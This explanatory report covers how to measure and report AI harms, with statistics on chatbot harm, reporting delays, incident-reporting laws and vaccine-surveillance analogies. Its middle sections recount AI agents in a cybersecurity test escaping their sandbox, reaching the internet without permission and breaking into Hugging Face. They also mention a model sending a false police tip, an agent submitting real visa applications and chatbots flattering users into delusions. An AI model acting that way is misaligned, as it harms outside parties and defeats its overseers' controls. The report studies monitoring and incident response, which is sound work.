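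The estimates rely heavily on ChatGPT. To estimate exposure, Mengesha and colleagues multiplied the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot by OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users. To estimate harm, they multiplied exposure by the share of inadequate responses in OpenAI's tests of successive ChatGPT models, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Harm was therefore not measured independently. An error in the number of users would change exposure and harm equally and mostly cancel out of the harmful share, but an error in OpenAI's grading of its own models would change that share.

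Other companies' chatbots may not have improved as ChatGPT did. If they accounted for 40% of the conversations in 2025 and their harmful share stayed at 60%, the overall share would be 44% instead of 33%, and there would have been 5.3 million harmful conversations instead of 4 million. All of those companies' conversations would have to be harmful to cancel the improvement completely. Errors about other companies are therefore unlikely to change the direction of the result, as long as OpenAI's figures are right.

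Mengesha and colleagues give Mitigating a weight of 58.6%, with 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating. The 58.6% is not simply the probability that harm per conversation fell. They assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and drew many random values within those ranges. With the rounded figures in the table, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of draws, rises in 14% and stays roughly flat in 4%. Their method then reduces the weights to reflect doubt about the direction:

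1. Subtract the share of draws that rise from the share that fall, which gives about 69%. (The direction of exposure is almost certain, so it makes no difference here.)
2. Divide the 69% between Mitigating and Escalating in the ratio of 82 to 14, which gives about 59% and 10%.
3. Assign the remaining 31% to Unclassifiable.

The factors of two and 1.5 are rough judgments. If the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, the weight for Mitigating would fall to about 39%. The weights are useful for showing uncertainty, but they are not precise enough to justify the decimal place in 58.6%.

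The method works better with direct counts. US regulators recorded 537 crashes involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.4, and the method assigned a weight of 91% to "Mitigating". Mengesha and colleagues found the evidence too weak to classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or deepfake investment scams. Attackers do not report their attempts, so nobody can count the exposure.

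### Estimating the cases nobody reported

Capture-recapture estimates the number of missing cases from the overlap between two lists. Suppose a helpline knows of 60 people with chatbot-related delusions, a hospital knows of 50, and 10 people are on both lists. The helpline has found 10 of the hospital's 50 patients, or 20%. If it has also found 20% of all cases, the total is:

60 × 50 / 10 = 300

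The two lists contain 100 different people, so about 200 cases are on neither. When the overlap is this small, analysts often use Chapman's version of the formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* applies it to food poisoning. Here it gives an estimated total of 282 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 154 to 410.

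The calculation assumes that being on one list does not affect a person's chance of being on the other. Now suppose the helpline also sends 20 of its other callers to the same hospital. The hospital's list grows to 70 and the overlap to 30:

60 × 70 / 30 = 140

There are still 300 cases, but the estimate has fallen by more than half. The extra overlap exists only because the helpline refers people, but under the formula it implies that the lists are nearly complete. The estimate is also too low if one database copies entries from another or both draw on the same newspapers. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably share many sources, so capture-recapture on those two would make their coverage look much better than it is. Conversely, if people who see a psychiatrist feel no need to call a helpline, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.

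*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) used simulated data with a true total of 200,000 to test the effect of referrals. A model that assumed the lists were independent estimated 154,400. The paper also analysed real lists of 192,551 people in England with problem drug use, drawn from treatment services, arrests and probation. Four models fitted these data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000.

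*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists because, with only two, we can't tell whether they depend on each other. But when Jones and colleagues added a fourth list, of prisoners, the best-fitting model gave an even less plausible estimate of 1.6 million. Knowing how people get from one list to another seems more important than having many lists.

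Capture-recapture also requires matching people across data sources. *Evaluating undercounts in epidemics* explains that ordinary case counts cannot show how complete they are, because they don't identify who has been counted twice. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) linked VAERS reports of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination to cases in two research studies. Anonymous reports of chatbot harm could not be linked this way, so an agency using the method would have to collect names or other identifiers, which may deter people with something to hide from reporting.

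A random sample is a safer second list. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) calls it an anchor stream, and shows that the first list then doesn't need to be representative. For example, a university might have 20,000 students, 60 of whom have used a reporting form to report harm from a chatbot. If staff interview a random 2,000 students and find 30 cases, six of them already reported, the estimated total is 60 × 30 / 6 = 300, so the form has captured about 20% of cases.

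*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) sets three strict conditions. People must not learn they are in the sample until the chance to report voluntarily has passed, almost nobody may refuse, and the test must identify cases without error, although the last condition can be relaxed. As with a panel, people with delusions may refuse or deny that anything is wrong.

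### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy measures a different part of the product at the start of this section.

| Remedy | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure data from companies | Use of each product | Does not show how many harmed people report |
| Population surveys | Use, common harms and the share reported | Too few cases of rare harms |
| Recruited panels | Changes in harm and reporting over time | Members drop out or differ from other users |
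| Audits of non-reporters | The share of known cases that went unreported, and why | Requires access to records and people |

Exposure data is probably the easiest to obtain, since companies already have it, but it can misrepresent actual use. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* divided reports by the number of people with outpatient prescriptions. That number left out people who took only over-the-counter drugs, and a prescription does not show whether someone took the medicine or for how long. The number of chatbot accounts has similar faults. One person may have three accounts, and a user who asks for a recipe counts the same as one who talks to the chatbot all night. Hours of use by age group would be more informative.

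Surveys and panels reach people who never contact anyone about a harm, although they find few cases of rare harms. A survey can measure what share of fraud victims complained, and a panel can also show whether such a share changes over time, as the UK influenza panel did in 2009 for the share of people seeking medical care. Neither works well for people who do not recognise that they are ill.

Audits deal with that problem best because the auditor looks for cases without relying on the person harmed. Staff could check a random sample of psychiatric records for chatbot-related delusions, see which cases the clinicians had reported, and ask them about the rest. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) used a related method for two kinds of eye drops, comparing reactions per 10,000 daily doses in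 voluntary reports with the rate in a study that actively looked for reactions. An audit covers only people who reached a clinic, though, so it cannot replace a survey.

The remedies are most useful together. Suppose reports about a chatbot double in a year. The company's data shows that use rose by 20%, and audits show that the share of cases reported rose from 5% to 8%, a factor of 1.6. The harm rate then changed by a factor of 2 / (1.2 × 1.6) = 1.04, so almost the entire increase in reports came from greater use and more frequent reporting. But if each audit covered 400 cases, the factor of 1.6 could plausibly be anything from 0.9 to 2.7, and the harm rate could have fallen by 40% or risen by 80%. An agency would need audits several times larger to tell whether the chatbot had become more dangerous, and for a rare harm there may not be enough cases to audit.

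## Delays between harm, signal and response

An audit large enough to show whether a chatbot has become more dangerous may take months, and by then the company may have replaced the model. The time between a harm and the response to it is made up of several delays, and most of the methods covered so far shorten only the first one or two.

### Six dates to record

Suppose a chatbot update starts to reinforce one man's delusion. The dates below are invented.

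| What happens | Day | Days since the previous step | Possible cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm begins | 0 | – | – |
| His sister notices | 21 | 21 | He hides the conversations from her |
| She sends a report | 30 | 9 | She doesn't know where to send it |
| An analyst verifies it | 51 | 21 | Reviewers have a backlog |
| The analyst tells the regulator | 53 | 2 | Nobody is sure which regulator is responsible |
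| The company withdraws the update | 60 | 7 | The company disputes the cause |

Software that scanned his conversations might flag them on day 2 and send them straight to an analyst, saving 28 days. But if it also doubled the number of alerts waiting for review, verification would take 42 days instead of 21, and the company would withdraw the update on day 53, only a week earlier than before. An agency that records all six dates can see which delay is longest and spend its money on shortening it.

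The date when the harm began is often the hardest to establish. A delusion may grow over months, and relatives usually remember when they became alarmed, not when the belief began. A chat log can help because an analyst can search it for the first message that mentions the belief.

### The 7-1-7 target

Public health agencies have a target for these delays. In *7-1-7*, Frieden, Lee and colleagues (2021) proposed that countries detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible public health authority within one day of detection, and complete the early response within another seven days. The early response includes starting an investigation, confirming the disease in a laboratory, treating patients and informing the public, but it does not have to end the outbreak.

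*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response to public health threats in five countries* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) assesses 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda against that target.

| Stage | Target | Median time | Events that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 6 days | 22 (54%) |
| Notification | 1 day | 0 days | 29 (71%) |
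| Early response | 7 days | 8 days | 20 (49%) |
| All three | | | 11 (27%) |

Only about a quarter of the events met all three targets, even though the medians look respectable, because a delay at any one stage is enough to fail. The slowest detection took 157 days. Delays in detection were most common in health facilities, where a clinician may not suspect an unusual disease. Clinicians who do not ask about chatbots would probably delay the detection of AI harms in the same way.

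Nobody appears to have evaluated a set of AI incidents against 7-1-7. The target would suit a faulty update, such as OpenAI's sycophantic one, fairly well, but it would suit slow harms poorly. If a chatbot isolates a teenager and the change takes three weeks to become noticeable, no school can detect it in seven days. The agency would therefore do better to set a separate target for each kind of harm.

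### Correcting recent counts for late reports

Delays also distort trends. Reports about last month are still arriving, so last month nearly always looks better than it was. An agency can correct for this if it knows what share of reports usually arrives within a given time:

Estimated total = reports so far / share expected by now

In this invented example, an analyst looks at the data at the end of September:

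| Month of harm | Reports so far | Share expected by now | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| July | 27 | 90% | 30 |
| August | 21 | 70% | 30 |
| September | 12 | 40% | 30 |

The raw counts fall by 60% between June and September, but the corrected counts, which epidemiologists would call a nowcast, do not fall. A company that released a safety update in July might attribute the drop in the raw counts to that update.

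The latest estimate is the least certain. If each report has a 40% chance of having arrived by now, 12 reports are compatible with a total of about 19 to 47. The range for July is only about 27 to 34. The method also doesn't help when no reports have arrived, because zero divided by 40% is zero.

The 40% comes from older months, for which almost every report is in, so the correction is accurate only if people still report at the same speed. If a television story prompts people to report sooner, and 60% of September's reports have already arrived, the true total is 20 and the estimate of 30 is 50% too high. Calculating the share from recent months instead makes the correction too small, because the slow reports about those months have not arrived yet and reporting looks faster than it is.

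### Delays in the AI Incident Database

Abraham and colleagues applied delay corrections to the AI Incident Database. They give a mean reporting delay of 170 days for autonomous-vehicle incidents and a median of one day for deepfake incidents after 2021. These figures are not comparable, because one is a mean and the other is a median. Ten reports would have both a mean delay of 170 days and a median of one day if nine arrived after one day and the tenth after 1,691 days.

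The model that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the vehicle delays allows a fairer comparison. It is a log-normal curve, which suits data with many short delays and a few very long ones, and its median depends on a single parameter:

Median delay = e^2.84 = 17 days

Under this curve, about 59% of incidents enter the record within 30 days, so if 20 incidents were recorded within a month of happening, the total would be about 34. But the curve implies a mean delay of about 490 days, nearly three times the observed mean, so it fits the longest delays poorly. Although the 17-day figure is rough, it suggests that vehicle incidents take longer to be reported than deepfakes.

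That difference is plausible because a fake video of a politician does its harm in public, where a journalist can see it the same day, while a company that loses money to a cloned voice may keep quiet for months. The one-day median may also understate the delay, because slow reports about recent deepfakes had not yet arrived when the data ended in September 2025.

Deepfakes have been reported quickly, but the response has been slow. After one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber immediately suspended its autonomous driving, and several states investigated. Deepfake tools have no comparable operator, and nobody can recall them now that anonymous users have copied them thousands of times. In the analysis by Abraham and colleagues, deepfake risk rose in March 2022 and stayed above its earlier level for all 43 months that followed.

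They date this rise about a year before the raw count of incidents surged. The software that found the change used data up to September 2025, so the result does not show that an agency could have had a year's warning. A test of early warning would have to use only the data available in each month, as Christakis and Fowler did for influenza.

Abraham and colleagues report that risk fell significantly after TikTok introduced a deepfake policy in August 2020, but that later international declarations and laws had no such effect. They infer that a measure works if it reaches a platform that can remove the material. That seems likely, but the evidence from TikTok is weak because the database recorded almost no deepfake incidents in 2020.

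### The Hugging Face intrusion as a detection timeline

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 is a useful example because both companies have published the dates of events, some with times to the minute. The table draws mainly on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What came to light | Who or what detected it | What followed |
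|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | People: an internal team at OpenAI | The leaders of incident response still did not grasp its significance in early July |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity in OpenAI's research systems | Software; staff traced it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff let the test continue |
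| 4–5 July | An internal service failed late on 4 July | Software raised an alert on 5 July; staff then found that agents had taken control of the service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| About 13 July | An intruder in Hugging Face's systems | Software at Hugging Face | Staff shut the intruder out, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Software; staff linked it to the test | Staff began stopping the test five and a half hours later |
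| 20 July | The two companies were investigating the same incident | People at both companies | OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July |

Software raised four of these six alarms, and people raised the first and the last. A team noticed the agents' behaviour in May, about a month before the first software alert. As with the two employees' emails to executives, someone inside the company had useful information, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not act on it.

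The decision on 27 June to let the test continue was probably the most damaging. The software had worked, and staff had correctly identified the source two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A likely reason is that the test was meant to show whether models could hack, so signs of hacking looked normal. Staff on a psychiatric ward face a similar problem, because one more patient with delusions does not stand out.

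Hugging Face's software detected the attack on the company about six days before OpenAI's alert of 19 July. That alert came from activity inside OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the attack, so OpenAI's monitoring never detected the attack itself.

Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* reports that Hugging Face's systems recognised the attack but failed to get the attention of human operators, and that defences had blocked many earlier attempts over several days without anyone looking into them. Kaspersky sells security products, so it has an interest in pointing out such lapses. But Hugging Face, whose systems the intruder had moved through over a weekend, has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

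Hugging Face sped up verification by using AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. Staff then switched to an open-weight model on the company's own computers. An agency that plans to investigate AI harms with AI should test beforehand whether its chosen model will accept transcripts about suicide or fraud.

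### How the two companies made the link

After reading Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI dates this inquiry to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Hugging Face had written that it did not know which model the attacker used.

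On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face access credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because of its own incident, and that its investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the evidence, and their staff connected it by talking to each other. Software could have made the connection sooner if both companies had sent such details to a shared database, but companies are often reluctant to share them during an investigation.

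### Activity in May and April

Outsiders did not learn until August how early the incident had begun. Willison, a software developer, reconstructed the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, and dated the agents' first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. OpenAI's report later in August added that its internal team had noticed such behaviour around the time of that first access. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (IANS, 2026) interprets the evidence similarly. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

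Agents had also written files to Hugging Face's platform on 26 May, during an unrelated task. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. The earliest known sign is a file that agents left on the internal service on 20 April, 90 days before the alert of 19 July.

Whether the companies met the 7-1-7 target depends on which of these dates marks the start:

- *From the first break-in at Hugging Face on 11 July:* Hugging Face detected the attack in about two days. OpenAI's alert came after eight days, one too late, but it then told Hugging Face and began its response within about a day.
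- *From the unauthorised internet access on 26 May:* staff noticed almost at once, so OpenAI met the target for detection. It missed the target for notification badly, since the leaders responsible had still not understood the problem about six weeks later.

The second reading is more useful for prevention because it shows that faster detection would have made little difference unless someone had also passed the information on. An agency that evaluates only the harm would miss this.

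### Whether OpenAI's other safeguards would have caught it

For the test, OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the incident. It makes three separate claims of differing strength.

The first is that its safety classifiers would have flagged the models' output as unsafe. They surely would have, but the test consisted of hacking tasks, so the classifiers would have flagged permitted attacks along with forbidden ones. Even thousands of correct alerts would not have shown that the agents had left the test.

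The second claim concerns auto-review, in which another model checks risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each sequence OpenAI tested. That is better evidence, because the reviewer can block an action without waiting for a person. But OpenAI does not say how many harmless actions the reviewer would also have blocked, and staff may turn off a tool that interrupts them too often.

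The third claim, from OpenAI, is that newer software that reads a model's written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running. But OpenAI already knew what to look for, as Adler did with the Brooks transcripts. An earlier alert would also not have been enough by itself. Staff had received one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and had let the test continue.

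For that reason, OpenAI's new rule for responders may matter more than the new software. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff who receive a serious alert are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert on 27 June was real, so under this rule staff would have had to pause the activity. The rule will cause some unnecessary pauses, especially if the software raises many alerts about odd but harmless behaviour.

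### Who must report, to whom and by when

The table gives the main duties under the European, Californian and New York reporting laws as of December 2026.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of the system | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
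| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | Providers of the model | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
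| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines. Companies that sign it have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, such as harm to someone's health. They then send updates until the incident is resolved. The first report can therefore be incomplete, which is sensible because a company rarely understands an incident within two days.

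Abraham and colleagues propose extending this approach to all kinds of AI incidents, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. Timely reports would also make nowcasts more reliable, because less of the recent count would be an estimate.

All of these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident or determines that one has occurred, so they don't limit the time before that. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months. Anthropic could easily have met a 15-day deadline, since most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew. A company that searches its logs less often would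 trigger fewer deadlines, so a regulator should also ask how often companies search.

It can also be unclear when a company learned of an incident. OpenAI arguably learned of this one in late May, when a team saw the behaviour, or on 27 June, 5 July, 19 July or 20 July. If a 72-hour deadline had applied from 27 June, the report would have been due on 30 June, eleven days before the first break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody can tell whether a regulator would have stopped the tests in that time, but it could have asked why they were continuing.

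### Events below the thresholds

The Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported in California. Officials there said that it fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. SB 53 covers four kinds of event:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
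- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

The attack injured nobody, so it does not fall under the third category, however far the agents strayed. New York's definition closely follows California's, so New York's shorter deadline will not by itself lead to more incidents being reported.

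The EU's threshold is lower. It defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack. But GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation or routinely make developers share what they learned, so a report to the authorities may not help another company avoid the same failure.

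The next table applies these definitions to events from this and earlier sections. Every row except the first is an interpretation that no authority has ruled on.

| Event | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face | OpenAI notified the authorities | Below the threshold, according to officials |
| OpenAI staff see agents reach the internet without permission | Probably below | Probably below |
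| An AI model sends a false tip to the police | Probably below, unless it leads to serious harm | Below |
| A chatbot tells a patient to refuse medication, and he takes it anyway | Below, because no harm followed | Below |
| A user is hospitalised with a delusion that a chatbot endorsed | Possibly covered, if a causal link is reasonably likely | Almost certainly below |

The last row matters most for a sentinel network in psychiatric clinics. European law could cover such a case, but the company would first have to hear of it and then accept that its chatbot was a likely cause. Shah and Morrin could not establish that for their patient even after treating him. In California, hundreds of such cases could occur without triggering a duty to report. The state must also give the public a way to report, but only for the same four kinds of event.

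### The federal process begun in October 2026

The US government has started to set up a broader system. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day three federal agencies, responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, published practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer describes these practices as voluntary. In early November the government was still building the reporting process.

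The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The unauthorised internet access in May would very probably have qualified as one or the other. So would an episode Anthropic disclosed in October, in which a model meant to fill in a practice form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live government website, none of which were processed.

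These definitions cover much of what the state laws leave out, but they apply to agents that cross boundaries. A chatbot that flatters a user into a delusion stays within its operator's controls, so its conversations would not count as control incidents, no matter how ill the user became.

GovAI proposes mandatory reporting that covers near misses and extends to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It points out that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that rogue agents had breached. Existing reporting duties evidently did little to reveal them. A wider duty would produce far more reports, most of them about events that caused no harm, and regulators would need enough staff to read them.

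Companies have a strong reason to write as little as possible, because a frank report helps a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what failed and when staff knew about it. In August, two days before OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over the attack, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. The protection would have to be narrow enough that a company could not escape responsibility for serious harm just by reporting it first.

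## Combining human reports with automated monitoring

Company reports, sentinel sites and software will often detect the same cases, so a new source can add much less than its sensitivity suggests. If software detects 60% of the cases of some harm and people report 20%, the two together could find anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how much they overlap.

| Overlap | At least one source detects | Both detect |
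|---|---|---|
| People report only cases that software also detects | 60% | 20% |
| Detections are independent | 68% | 12% |
| People report only cases that software misses | 80% | 0% |

If detections are independent, software misses 40% of cases and people miss 80%, so both miss 40% × 80% = 32%. A more general formula covers all three rows:

Combined sensitivity = software's sensitivity + (people's sensitivity × share of people's cases that software missed)

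An agency can directly measure the share of confirmed human reports that software missed, without assuming, as capture-recapture does, that people and software detect harms independently. It asks the company which of the reported conversations its software had already flagged. If people report 20% of all harms and software missed 40% of those, human reports add 8 percentage points to the share of harms detected.

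Software and people may both detect the same case, such as when someone tells both a chatbot and a friend about a suicide plan. Organisers can reduce this overlap by recruiting people who observe harm offline, where logs don't record it. This should move the total towards 80%.

False alarms also matter. In another invented example, 100 of 100,000 users are harmed. Software raises 940 false alerts, people send 30 false reports, and the two sources are independent.

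| Rule | Real cases found | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 60 | 940 | 6% |
| People alone | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Act on either | 68 | 970 | 7% |
| Act only when both agree | 12 | 0 or 1 | about 98% |

Acting on a concern from either source finds the most cases but also raises the most false alarms. Requiring both sources to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but misses 88 of the 100 cases. The 98% is also optimistic, because people and software can make the same mistake. An agency can use different rules for different decisions. For example, it can open an inquiry when either source raises a concern, but require both to agree before it recommends a costly measure.

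### Three ways to join the streams

The two sources can run side by side, or one can direct the other.

| | Parallel streams | Reports first | Software first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Software and people send alerts to the same analysts | Several people report something unusual | Software finds an unusual cluster |
| Step 2 | Analysts merge duplicates | Analysts turn the reports into a precise question | Analysts ask sentinel sites to look for a specified harm |
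| Step 3 | Analysts investigate alerts from either source | Software tests the question across all records | Sites report what they find, including nothing |
| Main weakness | Analysts have to read many false alerts | The records may contain no trace of the harm | Harms that software never flags go unexamined |

Parallel streams are the best of the three for noticing new harms, because analysts can review each source without waiting for the other. They also take the most work. With the figures above, analysts would read 1,038 alerts to find 68 cases.

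Starting with human reports requires far fewer readers than starting with automated monitoring. Suppose three psychiatrists each report a patient whom a chatbot told to stop taking medication. The company can then search all its conversations for that advice and compare how often it appeared before and after the chatbot's latest update.

Automated monitoring can also prompt human checks. If a classifier shows that a chatbot has recently become much more flattering, clinicians at the sentinel sites can check whether anyone is getting ill. However, the warning itself could lead clinicians to find more cases. Asking them about two chatbots, without saying which one prompted the request, would reduce this bias.

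### How a vaccine signal was tested

Vaccine safety agencies often start with reports, as they did with the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield. In trials before its licence in August 1998, five of 10,054 infants who received it developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction, compared with one of 4,633 who did not. Chance could explain the difference, but the label mentioned the condition and asked doctors to report cases to VAERS, the US reporting system for vaccines.

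VAERS had received ten reports by 2 June 1999 and 15 by early July. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compared them with the number of cases expected by chance. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by 1 June, and the normal rate in New York was 51 cases per 100,000 infants per year:

Expected cases in the week after a dose = 1,500,000 × 51/100,000 × 1/52 = 14.7

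Of the infants vaccinated by then whose cases were reported to VAERS, only 11 had developed intussusception within a week of vaccination. That count was no higher than expected without the vaccine, but doctors don't report every case. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, a later account, estimates that about half went unreported, so 11 reports would mean about 22 cases. VAERS had also received only four reports of intussusception after other vaccines in the previous eight years.

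Without waiting for more reports, the CDC asked Kaiser Permanente in Northern California for its data, which included records of both vaccinations and hospital visits. It also started two larger studies.

| Study | Data | Risk compared with unvaccinated infants (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser, preliminary | 16,627 doses; one case within a week of a dose | 5.7 times (0.7 to 50) |
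| Case-control study in 19 states | 429 infants with the condition, 1,763 without | 37 times (12.6 to 110) |
| Cohort study in managed care organisations | 463,277 children, of whom 56,253 had received the vaccine | 30 times (8.8 to 105) |

The risks in the last two rows are for days three to seven after the first dose. Only the Kaiser result was available in July, along with a similar rate from Minnesota, and neither was statistically significant. On 16 July, 44 days after the tenth report, the CDC nevertheless recommended suspending vaccination. Three weak sources of evidence pointed to the same risk, and a pause would do little harm because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country. The larger studies later confirmed the risk, at one extra case per 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October.

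By the end of the year, VAERS had 112 reports of cases that had begun before mid-August. Most of these reports arrived after the CDC publicised the problem, which suggests that doctors had reported well under half of cases before then.

The CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink now makes this kind of testing routine. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) describes weekly updates from health organisations on vaccinations and on visits to hospitals, emergency departments and clinics. These updates provide the denominator and the comparison group that VAERS lacks. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Vaccine Safety Datalink Relies on EHR Data From Integrated Health Systems*, researchers can use the weekly data to test for specific problems identified through VAERS or experience in other countries.

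The Datalink's size matters because the harms are rare. Kaiser's 9,802 vaccinated infants would have produced only about one extra case. The Datalink now covers 13 organisations and more than 12 million people a year (Sundaram, 2026, *2026 Updates on Vaccine Safety for Viral Illnesses*). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built its Sentinel system on the same model. Fahey's *The Pioneering Role of the Vaccine Safety Datalink Project (VSD)* reports that Sentinel covers 16 health plans and nearly 100 million people, though those figures are some years old. Despite its name, FDA Sentinel is a network of databases, with no recruited observers watching for harm.

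Testing can also clear a vaccine. Some researchers had suspected that measles vaccines cause inflammatory bowel disease, but a Datalink study found no increased risk, according to the CDC. Without such a study, people might have kept filing reports because of the suspicion, and those reports would have seemed to support it.

A negative result can still be wrong when the risk is small. By September 2007, VAERS had received 160 reports of intussusception after RotaTeq, a later rotavirus vaccine. Cases clustered in the first week after vaccination, but the overall rate was not above normal, and two Datalink analyses found no increase in risk. Later research found 0.7 to 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants after the first dose, roughly a tenth of RotaShield's risk. Experts at a meeting summarised by Yen and colleagues judged that the benefits of current rotavirus vaccines outweigh this risk.

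VAERS may soon become harder to interpret. In October 2026 the US health department announced a plan that includes paying doctors who report suspected vaccine injuries (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Payment will probably bring in more reports even if the number of injuries stays the same. CIDRAP's opinion article *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries* argues that the plan will make the evidence worse.

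The vaccine model does not transfer easily to chatbots. A health plan can see both the vaccination and the hospital visit, but a chatbot company has the conversation and a hospital has the diagnosis, so neither can calculate a relative risk unless patients agree to link the two records. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, so an independent party should check its search.

### The phishing experiment

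Phishing emails trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) tested employees as detectors of phishing at a company with more than 56,000 staff. From July 2019 to October 2020, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees, at random times. Staff knew that the company ran such exercises but did not know about the study. They could report any suspicious email with a button.

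Employees reported 11,035 of the 117,864 simulated emails, or 9.4%. Any one employee is therefore unlikely to report a given email, but a real campaign reaches many people, and one prompt report may be enough. About 10% of reports arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a campaign reached 100 employees, 8 to 25 would report it, and that at least one report would very probably arrive within five minutes.

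The five-minute estimate looks optimistic. If each report has a 10% chance of arriving within five minutes, the chance of getting at least one in that time is 57% with eight reports and 93% with 25. The chance of getting at least one within half an hour is at least 94%, even with eight reports. No email in the experiment went to thousands of people at once, so these speeds are extrapolations for a mass campaign.

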